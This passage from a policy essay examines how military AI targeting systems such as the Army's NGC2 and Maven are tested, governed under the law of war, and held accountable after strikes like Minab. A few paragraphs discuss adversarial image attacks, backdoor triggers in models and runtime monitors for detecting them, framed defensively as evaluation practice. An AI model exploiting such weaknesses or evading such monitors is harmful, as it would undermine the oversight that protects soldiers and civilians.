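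Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports a different objection, that people should discuss such concerns instead of writing them down. A discussion may well be quicker, but without the memo, an auditor could not check the later claims of repair against a dated description of the prototype.

The Army has since described its security process in more detail. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 now combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that scanning continues afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. Axios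 does not report what they found. The officials' statements address the memo's complaint about unassessed software more directly than its complaint about missing user logs.

*Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds some independent evidence. After a test in January and February 2026, the Army's own test command reported progress across NGC2 but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats to later tests, though Army Cyber Command had been assessing the platform's defences over the same year. GAO mainly examined schedule and cost, and its audit can't show whether the Army fixed the problems in Chiulli's memo.

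### How evaluators examine such a system

Chiulli's role was to decide on an authorisation to operate, in which an official reviews the security evidence for a system and formally accepts the remaining risk. For ordinary safeguards, an assessor can check whether a log exists and whether a user without clearance can open a secret file. For the model, no common standard establishes whether it is acceptable for hostile inputs to cause errors 2% of the time. The limit should be stricter when the output can lead to a missile strike than when it is used to order spare parts.

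The evidence also goes out of date. If each of a platform's 40 applications is updated once a month, almost two updates arrive every working day. About 19 would arrive during a two-week test, so the testers could never finish testing the combination they started with.

With ordinary software, engineers can list the lines that an update changed and test whatever depends on them, but retraining a model can change all its weights. Suppose the old and new versions of the lorry model each misclassify 600 of 10,000 test images, but 250 of the new version's errors are on images the old one got right. If most of those 250 images show ambulances, the update has made the model more dangerous without changing its overall accuracy.

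In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the system with its owner's permission. If they fail, that is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because they may have missed flaws. If a system has ten flaws and the testers have a 70% chance of finding each one independently, their chance of finding all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. For AI, the flaw may also lie in what the model has learned, in which case there is no faulty line of code to correct.

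Red-teaming a model means trying to make it misbehave, for example with altered images. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, the sampling rule for data audits gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. However, an enemy doesn't choose attempts at random and can keep using one that works. The National Academies' committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every backdoor trigger. It also found that models trained to resist known attacks do not resist new ones, and that making a model resistant often reduces its ordinary performance.

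The committee also criticised research on such attacks for relying on standard sets of test images, which poorly represent combat, and for assuming that the attacker has free access to the model. It thought such attacks were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, which have the usual protections. The NGC2 memo is a reason to check that each system actually has these protections. NGC2 was an Army prototype, not a deployed Air Force system, but it reportedly lacked basic access controls.

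Operational testing comes closest to examining the whole decision, because soldiers or other ordinary users work with the complete system in conditions resembling combat. Testers can see whether a false position on the map fools the analyst as well as the software. This matters because the National Academies' committee found that researchers still don't understand well how attacks affect people who work with AI.

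Cybersecurity tests of a whole system are hard to fit into a schedule of frequent releases. For example, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reports in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* that the Air Force released new versions of its cloud-based command software every quarter in the 2024 fiscal year, while its test centre postponed the operational assessment because the software was not mature enough. DOT&E also had too little data to judge whether a set of systems used by US Cyber Command could keep working under cyberattack.

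Inventories help people decide what to test and repair. A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, including free libraries written by outside developers. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the unit can look up every program that contains it. According to FedTech (2025), the Army was automating these lists in 2025 and scanned every change to its code.

An inventory for a targeting platform also needs entries for models and data. A model's entry could give the hash of its file, its supplier, its training data and any older model it was adapted from. If the lorry model turned out to have a backdoor, the unit could then find every other model adapted from the same older model. Engineers can use the hash to confirm that two units have the same file, but not to learn how the model behaves. An inventory is also only as complete as the information suppliers provide.

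Because testing can't find everything, the National Academies' committee recommends monitoring models while they run. Testers can simulate a backdoor and check whether the monitor detects the drop in the model's performance. The committee also wants the Air Force to apply "zero trust" to all its AI systems. Under this approach, each user, device and program must keep proving its identity and gets access only to what it needs. When the committee wrote in 2023, the Pentagon was applying its zero-trust strategy only to office and administrative networks. With the stolen account, zero trust would limit what the intruder could reach, but it wouldn't protect the positions and logs if the technician's job still required access to both.

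### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over badly tested weapons, to judge independently whether new weapons work. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires the office to evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests, including tests against possible enemy action.

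In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped, and had fewer secure rooms for examining classified programmes.

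The number of programmes the office oversees also fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026). Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cuts, but the letter's figures fit better with GAO's description of 173 programmes in 2025. On the letter's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. Not every removal was a loss of oversight, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes and testing of others was complete.

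As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a system with an undetected problem.

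The public can now also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, its director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding such reports could lead to soldiers' deaths, and she and other lawmakers argued in a letter that the law requires a public, unclassified version.

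The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since details that are harmless individually can be useful to an adversary when combined. But the office had long warned the public without describing particular flaws. In 2015, it reported that an earlier Army network, WIN-T, "continues to demonstrate cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and Fortune (2016) noted that its public reports did not identify specific vulnerabilities. Restricting the old reports may also achieve little, because POGO (2026), a group that monitors government, has put copies online. Future reports are easier to keep from adversaries, but the restriction would also keep them from independent researchers.

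### Faster approvals against thorough testing

Supporters of faster approval argue that delay also leads to deaths. In *Army leaders*, a U.S. Army article about NGC2, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll calls moving too slowly the biggest risk to national security. Liang (2025) reports in *The INSIDER daily digest* that Hegseth told defence companies in November 2025 to move faster and "assume risk".

Speed can also improve security. FedTech reports that an Army centre installed a security update for CamoGPT, an AI platform for managing equipment, in hours instead of months. If approval takes three months, an enemy who learns of the flaw can exploit it during that time. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tests NGC2, told Axios that dismantling the whole platform for security scans would "take forever".

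Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, object that armed forces have often sidelined testing to deploy AI quickly. They accept that a company can often release an imperfect civilian product and correct it later, but argue that this is much harder to justify when an error can kill. They also point out that users extended Project Maven's video tool to targeting. A security review of the original tool would not have covered targeting.

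Less testing does not guarantee faster delivery. GAO found in 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up its weapons programmes. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, including that testers should join programmes early and test repeatedly as a system develops. According to GAO, the Pentagon agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and rejected one. Warren and her colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

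DOT&E wants earlier testing. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining tests by contractors, developers and military users and building diagnostic tools into software. This should reveal flaws while they are still cheap to fix. But if the office relies on contractors' test data, it needs enough staff to check how they collected it and to repeat some tests itself.

Congress has tried to influence both testing and NGC2 through defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set Pentagon policy. Section 904 of the act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. The lawmakers who signed Warren's letter say GAO's audit shows that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a version of the act before Congress in December 2025 would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the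 Pentagon provided more evidence that the system works. Withholding money gives officials a reason to produce such evidence, but it could delay security repairs.

Armed forces could resolve part of this conflict by sorting updates by what they can change. A repair to the map viewer could go out within hours after automatic checks, if engineers can quickly restore the old version. New model weights, a different alert threshold, wider permissions or any change to the logs would wait until someone outside the programme had tested them. The unit would also repeat a fixed set of tests on the whole chain after every update, because even a repair to the map viewer could put a correct label in the wrong place.

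An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a platform records its users' actions and whether a junior account can open files above its clearance. According to Chiulli's memo, NGC2 failed both checks while soldiers were already testing it. No unit should use a platform for real targets until it passes both, however urgent the need, because without a log nobody can later tell whether an action came from a stolen account or an honest mistake.

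## What the law of war requires of a system that is hard to review

An audit trail would help investigators find a stolen account or an outdated database entry, but it is less clear whether the law of war requires armed forces to keep one. Some treaties require records about weapons. States bound by the rules on landmines, for example, must record where they lay mines so that someone can find and clear them later. No treaty requires a similar record of why a force chose a target or what its software recommended. Such a duty would have to follow from the broader duties to review new weapons, verify targets and investigate suspected violations.

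Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review weapons and verify targets. The United States has not joined it. However, Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires the same of states outside the protocol, but the US, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own rules.

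Such a review can be quick. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo on weapons for shooting down drones that calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November, so the deadline may have changed (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

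Ten days may be enough to read test results but not to produce them, so the review depends heavily on what the lawyers can require before the ten days begin. For the lorry model, they would need to know what the unit plans to attack with its help, how often the model is wrong for each type of vehicle and landscape, and what the analyst sees on the screen. The lawyers can get all of this information even if the model is opaque, but only for conditions in which someone has tested it.

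Lawyers can also approve a system for some circumstances and not others. They might allow the lorry model on open desert roads but not in towns, where it misidentifies too many vehicles. Only a record of where the unit used the model could then show whether the unit had kept to that condition.

It is uncertain whether Article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that suggests targets injures nobody by itself, and if every program that informs an attack needed a weapons review, lawyers would have to review spreadsheets and weather forecasts. But the article also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which is broader than weapons. A force that lets software rank its targets has arguably adopted a new method, even if its missiles are old. A sensible test would be whether a fault in the software could easily lead the force to attack the wrong thing. The lorry model would need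 a review under this test, but most spreadsheets would not.

The September memo shows what a narrower reading can miss. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, would not face extensive review. But if the sensor's software mistakes a small civilian aircraft for a drone, a crew may shoot the aircraft down.

Retraining raises a different problem, because Article 36 applies to new weapons but does not specify when a changed weapon becomes new. The memo deals with a similar question in safety reviews, which the armed services may repeat for the same system and use only if a material change creates new risk. Engineers may not know whether retraining has created new risk until they test the model, because it can misidentify ambulances more often while its overall accuracy stays the same. They therefore have to test it before anyone decides that a new review is unnecessary.

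Lawyers could make reviewing retrained models manageable by approving a range of changes in advance. They might set a maximum error rate for each class of object and a list of permitted uses. Engineers could release any retrained version that stayed within these limits and would send the others back for review. This works only if someone can link the version in use to its test results and approval. Article 36 does not mention such a link, but without one the state can't know whether it is using the model it reviewed. This need is probably the closest the article comes to requiring traceability.

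The memo also tells approvers to use existing test results from other services when commanders face the same threat. This saves time, but a model that did well in one landscape may fail in another, as Maven's early algorithms reportedly did in the Philippines.

### Verifying a target

Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the situation, the time available and the force's resources. Just Security argues that, at a minimum, target data must be reasonably current. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout the planning and execution of an attack, not only when a commander approves it.

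A lawyer judging whether a force met this duty would need to know what the decision-makers saw, how old the evidence was, how reliable the software was in such conditions, and what other checks they had time for. An audit trail and good test results would supply most of this information, even for an opaque model. The lawyer would still lack the model's reasons but could often reach a judgment without them.

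Under Article 52 of the protocol, when there is doubt about whether a school or similar building is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. Suppose a model rates a building as 70% likely to be a barracks and 25% likely to be a school. If the screen displays only the word "barracks", the commander may feel no doubt and never apply the presumption. A record of the model's scores and of what the screen displayed would show that the doubt existed and that the screen had left it out.

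### Whether an opaque recommendation can count as verification

The duty to verify leads to an argument against some automated systems:

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
2. To verify this, they need grounds that they can assess.
3. Some automated systems give them no such grounds.
4. Relying on one of these systems alone is therefore unlawful.

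The first premise restates Article 57, but the article requires only what is "feasible". A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop an incoming missile can't look for a second source, so acting on the system's classification may be all they can do. This exception for urgent defence doesn't help a force that attacks a building it has had on file for years, because that force can usually wait for a second source.

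The second premise seems to conflict with ordinary practice. Commanders rely on informants whose memories they can't inspect and on instruments they don't understand, because both have proved reliable. Tested reliability can also justify trusting an opaque model, so any version of the argument that requires an explanation for every output fails.

A good record does not remove the duty to make other feasible checks, however. Suppose that when a model labels a building as military, it is right 99% of the time, and that the remaining 1% are schools. An analyst then opens a recent image and sees a playground. Assume that playgrounds are visible at 60% of such schools and at 1% of military buildings. The odds that the building is military rather than a school were 99 to 1, and they become

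(99 × 0.01) : (1 × 0.6) = 0.99 : 0.6

The playground in the image raises the chance that the building is a school from 1% to about 38%. If the image had shown no playground, the chance would have fallen to about 0.4%. A one-minute check can change the decision even when the model is very reliable, so a force that has the time and the image must make the check. The model's record may be enough only when no better check is feasible.

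The third premise is true of fewer systems than critics of "black boxes" tend to suggest. A commander using a model that classifies vehicles has something to assess if testers have compared its labels with the truth in similar conditions and the commander knows the results. The commander has much less to assess if engineers retrained the model the night before and didn't test it.

The premise is strongest when nobody ever learns the right answer. In Airwars's fictional strike, software rated Christo 7 out of 10 for membership of the enemy army. If the attacking army rarely finds out whether the people the software rated were members, it can't measure how often a 7 is correct, however long it uses the system. It may also count everyone it kills as a member, which would make the system look perfect. A language model's interpretation of an enemy commander's intentions is hard to test for the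 same reason.

The conclusion applies only to forces that rely on such a system alone, and few would admit to this, since a person usually confirms the result. But an analyst who sees only the software's label, with nothing to compare it to, adds no further reason to believe it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The force then has to carry out verification before activation, by testing the weapon and limiting the types of target, the area and the time.

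The argument therefore applies to systems whose reliability nobody has tested or can test, but not to all opaque systems. It also concerns what people know when they decide, not what records they keep afterwards. A commander who studied a recent photograph and two independent reports, then deleted them all, would have met the duty to verify but would struggle to prove it.

### Investigating a suspected violation

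The duty to investigate comes closer to requiring records. According to Just Security, customary law obliges states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires the same, and a standing instruction makes reporting such incidents compulsory.

The law of war largely lets states decide how to investigate. The January 2023 Just Security article *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* explains that the law does not list the evidence an investigator must collect. States are expected to have "sufficient evidence" before bringing criminal charges for a war crime, but each state decides what is sufficient. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends using all feasible means to collect and preserve evidence, but this recommendation is not a treaty rule.

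Investigators may want logs, video, witness statements, weapon fragments and information from journalists or human rights groups. If the system is opaque, they can examine its inputs and outputs, but perhaps not how one led to the other. According to the 2023 article, digital systems can also make investigations easier, because software can record events that people would forget or never write down.

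Missing records may matter most when investigators must decide whether harm was an accident or the result of a wider fault. According to the article, critics have often accused states of calling harm an accident too readily. In the lorry case, the record of Report B's provenance led investigators to a changed search setting that could have affected other strikes. Without that record, they would have concluded that the unit had followed its rule and been unlucky.

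A state with a duty to investigate arguably must not use equipment that makes investigation impossible. One objection is that armies investigated shootings long before digital logs existed, and nobody considers a rifle unlawful because it keeps no record. But a rifle does not recommend whom to shoot, and investigators can question the soldier who fired it. Recording what software recommended also costs little.

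This makes a good case for an implied duty to keep logs of targeting software, but the duty is inferred from a general rule, and states could reasonably dispute it. Deleting logs after a credible allegation would be harder to defend, because the state would be destroying evidence it has a duty to examine.

### How lawyers have assessed the Minab strike

The legal debate about Minab depends mainly on verification. Just Security's March analysis distinguishes two possible breaches. The attack hit a civilian building, which on its face violates the rule that forces may attack only military targets. If the planners did not take all reasonable steps to check what the building was, they also violated Article 57.

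The US applies a more lenient test to the first breach. It considers the obligation met if the attacker reasonably believes, in good faith, that the target is lawful. This protects commanders who act on the best information they could get. But whether a belief was reasonable depends largely on what the person checked, so both questions are answered from the same records.

According to the analysis, it is hard to see on the known facts how the US could have done everything feasible. The site was fixed, American sensors could observe it, and unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. The US could argue that planners had only days to assess a long list of targets, but that argument would be stronger if Iran had attacked first and forced them to hurry. A country that chooses when to start a bombing campaign can also take longer over its target list, or leave out targets it has not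 checked.

The analysis also raises the question of whether anyone looked at the effects of the first missile before the others hit. If someone had programmed all of them in advance and no one reassessed between strikes, the US might have breached the duty of constant care. Launch logs and the images operators received that morning could show whether anyone reassessed.

A lawyer can judge the failure to check the old label without knowing how Maven ranked the site, so whether the ranking was opaque hardly affects this assessment. The software may have made the label look more credible, as Just Security suspects, but similar failures happened before AI was used in targeting. In 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map.

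In March, the International Commission of Jurists called for an investigation of the Minab strike as a potential war crime (ICJ, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission went further on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report does not bind the US.

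Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, not collateral damage from an attack on the base next door. The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target more than negligence. It found that the US had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly.

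The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. Earlier accounts had blamed an old database entry. Both could be true if staff considered the building military because of the entry and chose to strike it that day because of the intelligence. A recent satellite image could have shown that the entry was out of date, but verifying the commander's presence would have taken other intelligence.

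Just Security had been more cautious in March, arguing that a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake based on stale data would fall well short of that. The disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime and partly about what people at Central Command knew. Records showing that someone had dismissed a software warning about old intelligence would support the mission's finding of recklessness. If no warning reached the people who decided, negligence would be the more likely explanation.

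The White House did not answer these points in its published response. Its spokesperson, Anna Kelly, accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and that the US had withdrawn from the council. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but even if true, this does not rebut a charge of recklessness.

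Rona (2026), a lawyer who is not defending the US, also criticizes the mission's reasoning in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, commenting that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission may have lacked American evidence, since it wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev's (2026) newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

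The US has opened an investigation, which Just Security argues must by law be thorough, independent and public. The rules it cites support a duty to investigate much more than a duty to publish, and a 2023 Just Security article stresses how much discretion states have. The Pentagon may therefore be able to meet its legal duty without publishing the results.

### American policy and European law

The American rules that deal most directly with military AI are policies, which the government can change without a treaty or a new law. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 order on autonomous weapons, binds the department's own staff, but a defence secretary can replace it.

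The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a smaller role for people. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes a new chapter about future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates actions, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

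A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes present practice, so it does not contradict a doctrine about future practice. If people come to only monitor the system, as the doctrine describes, Article 57 will still apply, but they will have less opportunity to verify each target. Most of the verification would have to come from tests and from limits that people set in advance.

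Another recent American rule explicitly requires traceability. Since 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams that use AI to develop software have had to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record is meant to make AI-driven components traceable and their risks easier to assess. If an AI tool had written part of Maven's map display, the record could show which model was used. The rule covers how teams build software, so it does not require a record of the targets that Maven recommends.

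The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as programs that assess whether people can repay a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not require logs from a program that a European army uses only to rank targets.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle is not binding and does not specify what records would show who was responsible.

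The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

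Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

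According to the ICRC, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument in an October resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The word "instrument" can also cover a non-binding text, which may help explain why the resolution had more support than the proposal for a binding treaty.

The ICRC regretted the outcome in Geneva. It wants a binding agreement that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons overlaps with the argument from Article 57, because a user who can't predict what a weapon will attack has little basis for verifying the target beforehand. Human Rights Watch criticised the two-year mandate as "pushing the can down the road".

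Opponents of new rules can point out that the law of war already applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. The US and Russia have argued for years that this law is sufficient. A treaty written before states agree on definitions might also ban systems that would make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The weakness of this position is that existing law leaves many practical questions open. It does not specify when a retrained model needs a new review, how much testing a model needs before its output is sufficient grounds for an attack, or which records a force must keep for investigators. A treaty could settle these questions, and supporters could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating it outside the convention. But it would not bind countries that refused to join, which could include the US, Russia and Israel.

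The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and even a strong treaty on them might not cover Maven, the software in the Minab case, because it is a decision-support system. A rule that required logs only for autonomous weapons would not have required a log of the recommendation to strike the school.

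## Who is responsible when a decision cannot be reconstructed

If the law had required a log of the recommendation to strike the Minab school, investigators could use it to name everyone who handled the target, but they would still have to decide which of those people, if any, were to blame. Some philosophers argue that certain machines create a responsibility gap, in which someone suffers harm but it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it.

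### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary devices. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operating manual, even an unwritten one, describes what a device will do and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the user.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had chosen to make him wait.

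Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The reasoning of the two papers can be combined as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A commander who sends out a weapon that chooses its own targets does not control its choices.
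3. The designers of a machine that learns cannot foresee its choices.
4. The machine cannot take the blame, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. When such a weapon kills unlawfully, there is therefore nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and must adapt its morals and laws. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, and that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for the decision. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is wrong.

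Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each attack avoids the problem for a time, but he sees a version of it wherever people depend on software for their information. A fighter pilot may rely on a program that marks each aircraft as friend or foe when deciding whether to fire. The lorry analyst, who saw a cropped image and the word "launcher", was in much the same position.

### Commanders, designers and states

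One objection about control is that commanders choose to deploy the weapon. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, including those in use in 2007, but argues that it fails once a machine really makes its own choices. A model that labels vehicles has no aims of its own, so it doesn't choose in this sense, and the comparison with artillery still fits today's targeting software fairly well.

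Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves. This comparison may instead support holding commanders responsible. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use children under 15 to fight. A commander who does so is guilty whatever the children do afterwards. A commander could likewise be to blame for deploying an unfit weapon, even without controlling everything it does.

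The main objection about foresight is that designers can be negligent, and both papers allow for this. Matthias accepts that the lift's maker might be at fault for selling it without a proper warning, and Sparrow accepts that designers are responsible for negligent work. Sparrow adds that if the makers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway.

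People can also foresee errors in general without foreseeing a particular one. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic, such as the share of lifts that run close to their best, doesn't guarantee against mistakes and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This reply seems to dismiss statistics too quickly. A commander who knows that a model mislabels one vehicle in 20 can't tell which labels are wrong, but can foresee that some will be and demand a second check.

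States answer for their armed forces whatever tools those forces use. If Sparrow's condition is that someone must be answerable, a state might satisfy it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that individuals should answer as well, because punishing them deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps to avoid collective blame. The law of war also requires personal accountability for its gravest breaches.

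In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A minister who volunteered could hardly complain that it was unfair to have to resign after a later disaster. But volunteering can't make the minister guilty of a crime, because a promise to take the blame is not evidence of criminal intent.

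### A gap in responsibility and a gap in proof

Investigators may be unable to prove who was responsible even when someone was. The evidence that someone acted recklessly may be missing, or five people may blame one another with no way to show who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar problem: the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility after something goes wrong.

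Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, regards disputes about who did what as manageable because courts routinely settle them. A good audit trail supplies the evidence courts need to do so. But in a true responsibility gap, even a perfect record would only confirm that everyone had acted reasonably.

Two hypothetical strikes illustrate the difference. In each, a model labels a minibus as a missile carrier, a missile hits the minibus, and nine civilians die.

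In the logged strike, the developer had tested the model widely and disclosed its error rate. The commander had read the results and required a second image and a separate report for every target. The operator checked both. Dust and low sun made a folded awning on the roof look like a missile in both images, an error nobody had seen before, and an honest informant had made the same mistake.

In the unlogged strike, the developer had found that the model confused minibuses with missile carriers, and an engineer had warned the commander by phone. The commander told the unit to stop checking second images to save time. The operator saw only the label and confirmed it, as ordered. Nobody recorded any of this.

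| | Logged strike | Unlogged strike | What investigators can prove about the unlogged strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Made every required check; not to blame | Followed an order without knowing of the fault; little blame | Confirmed the target |
| Commander | Knew the error rate and guarded against it; not to blame | Knew of the fault and removed the check; reckless | Approved the strike, but perhaps not what they knew |
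| Developer | Tested the model and disclosed its limits; not to blame | Found the fault and gave a warning; not to blame for concealing it | The model has the fault, but not that anyone gave a warning |
| State | Its forces killed nine civilians but may have broken no rule | Its forces failed to verify the target; responsible | Missile fragments identify its forces, and a bystander's video shows passengers boarding |

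More records would not close the responsibility gap left by the logged strike, at least among the individuals involved. In the unlogged strike, the commander was reckless, but this can't be proved without a record. A recording of the engineer's call and a copy of the order to skip the second image would probably be enough to build a case. They would also help the developer, which otherwise can't prove that it gave the warning.

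Reckless people have an interest in keeping poor records. A court can't convict a commander of a war crime just because a log is missing, but an armed force can make failure to keep the log an offence in itself. Investigators then only have to prove that a required log doesn't exist.

A log can also prevent a later responsibility gap. For example, once the record of one strike shows that the model misidentifies folded awnings, a commander who uses the same version without an extra check can no longer claim that the next such error was unforeseeable.

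### Intent and knowledge

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing an attack from being legally responsible for it. A programmer's mistake may help to cause civilian deaths, but a war crime also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

Crootof explains that a person is guilty of a war crime only if they act "willfully", which courts usually take to mean intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain of it, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A programmer who deliberately makes an autonomous weapon attack civilians can therefore be guilty, as can an officer who recklessly releases one in a city when it can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The hard case is when nobody acts intentionally or recklessly but the weapon does what would be a war crime if a person did it deliberately.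 Crootof concludes that nobody is criminally liable in that case, and that nobody should be.

The reckless commander in the unlogged strike falls between these cases. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule applies. For a consequence, the accused must either want it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander knew that the label might be wrong, but not that civilians would die. A court that accepts recklessness could convict, while one that applies Article 30 strictly might not.

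A prosecutor could try to get around this by looking at many strikes together. If the commander approves 100 strikes and each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label is

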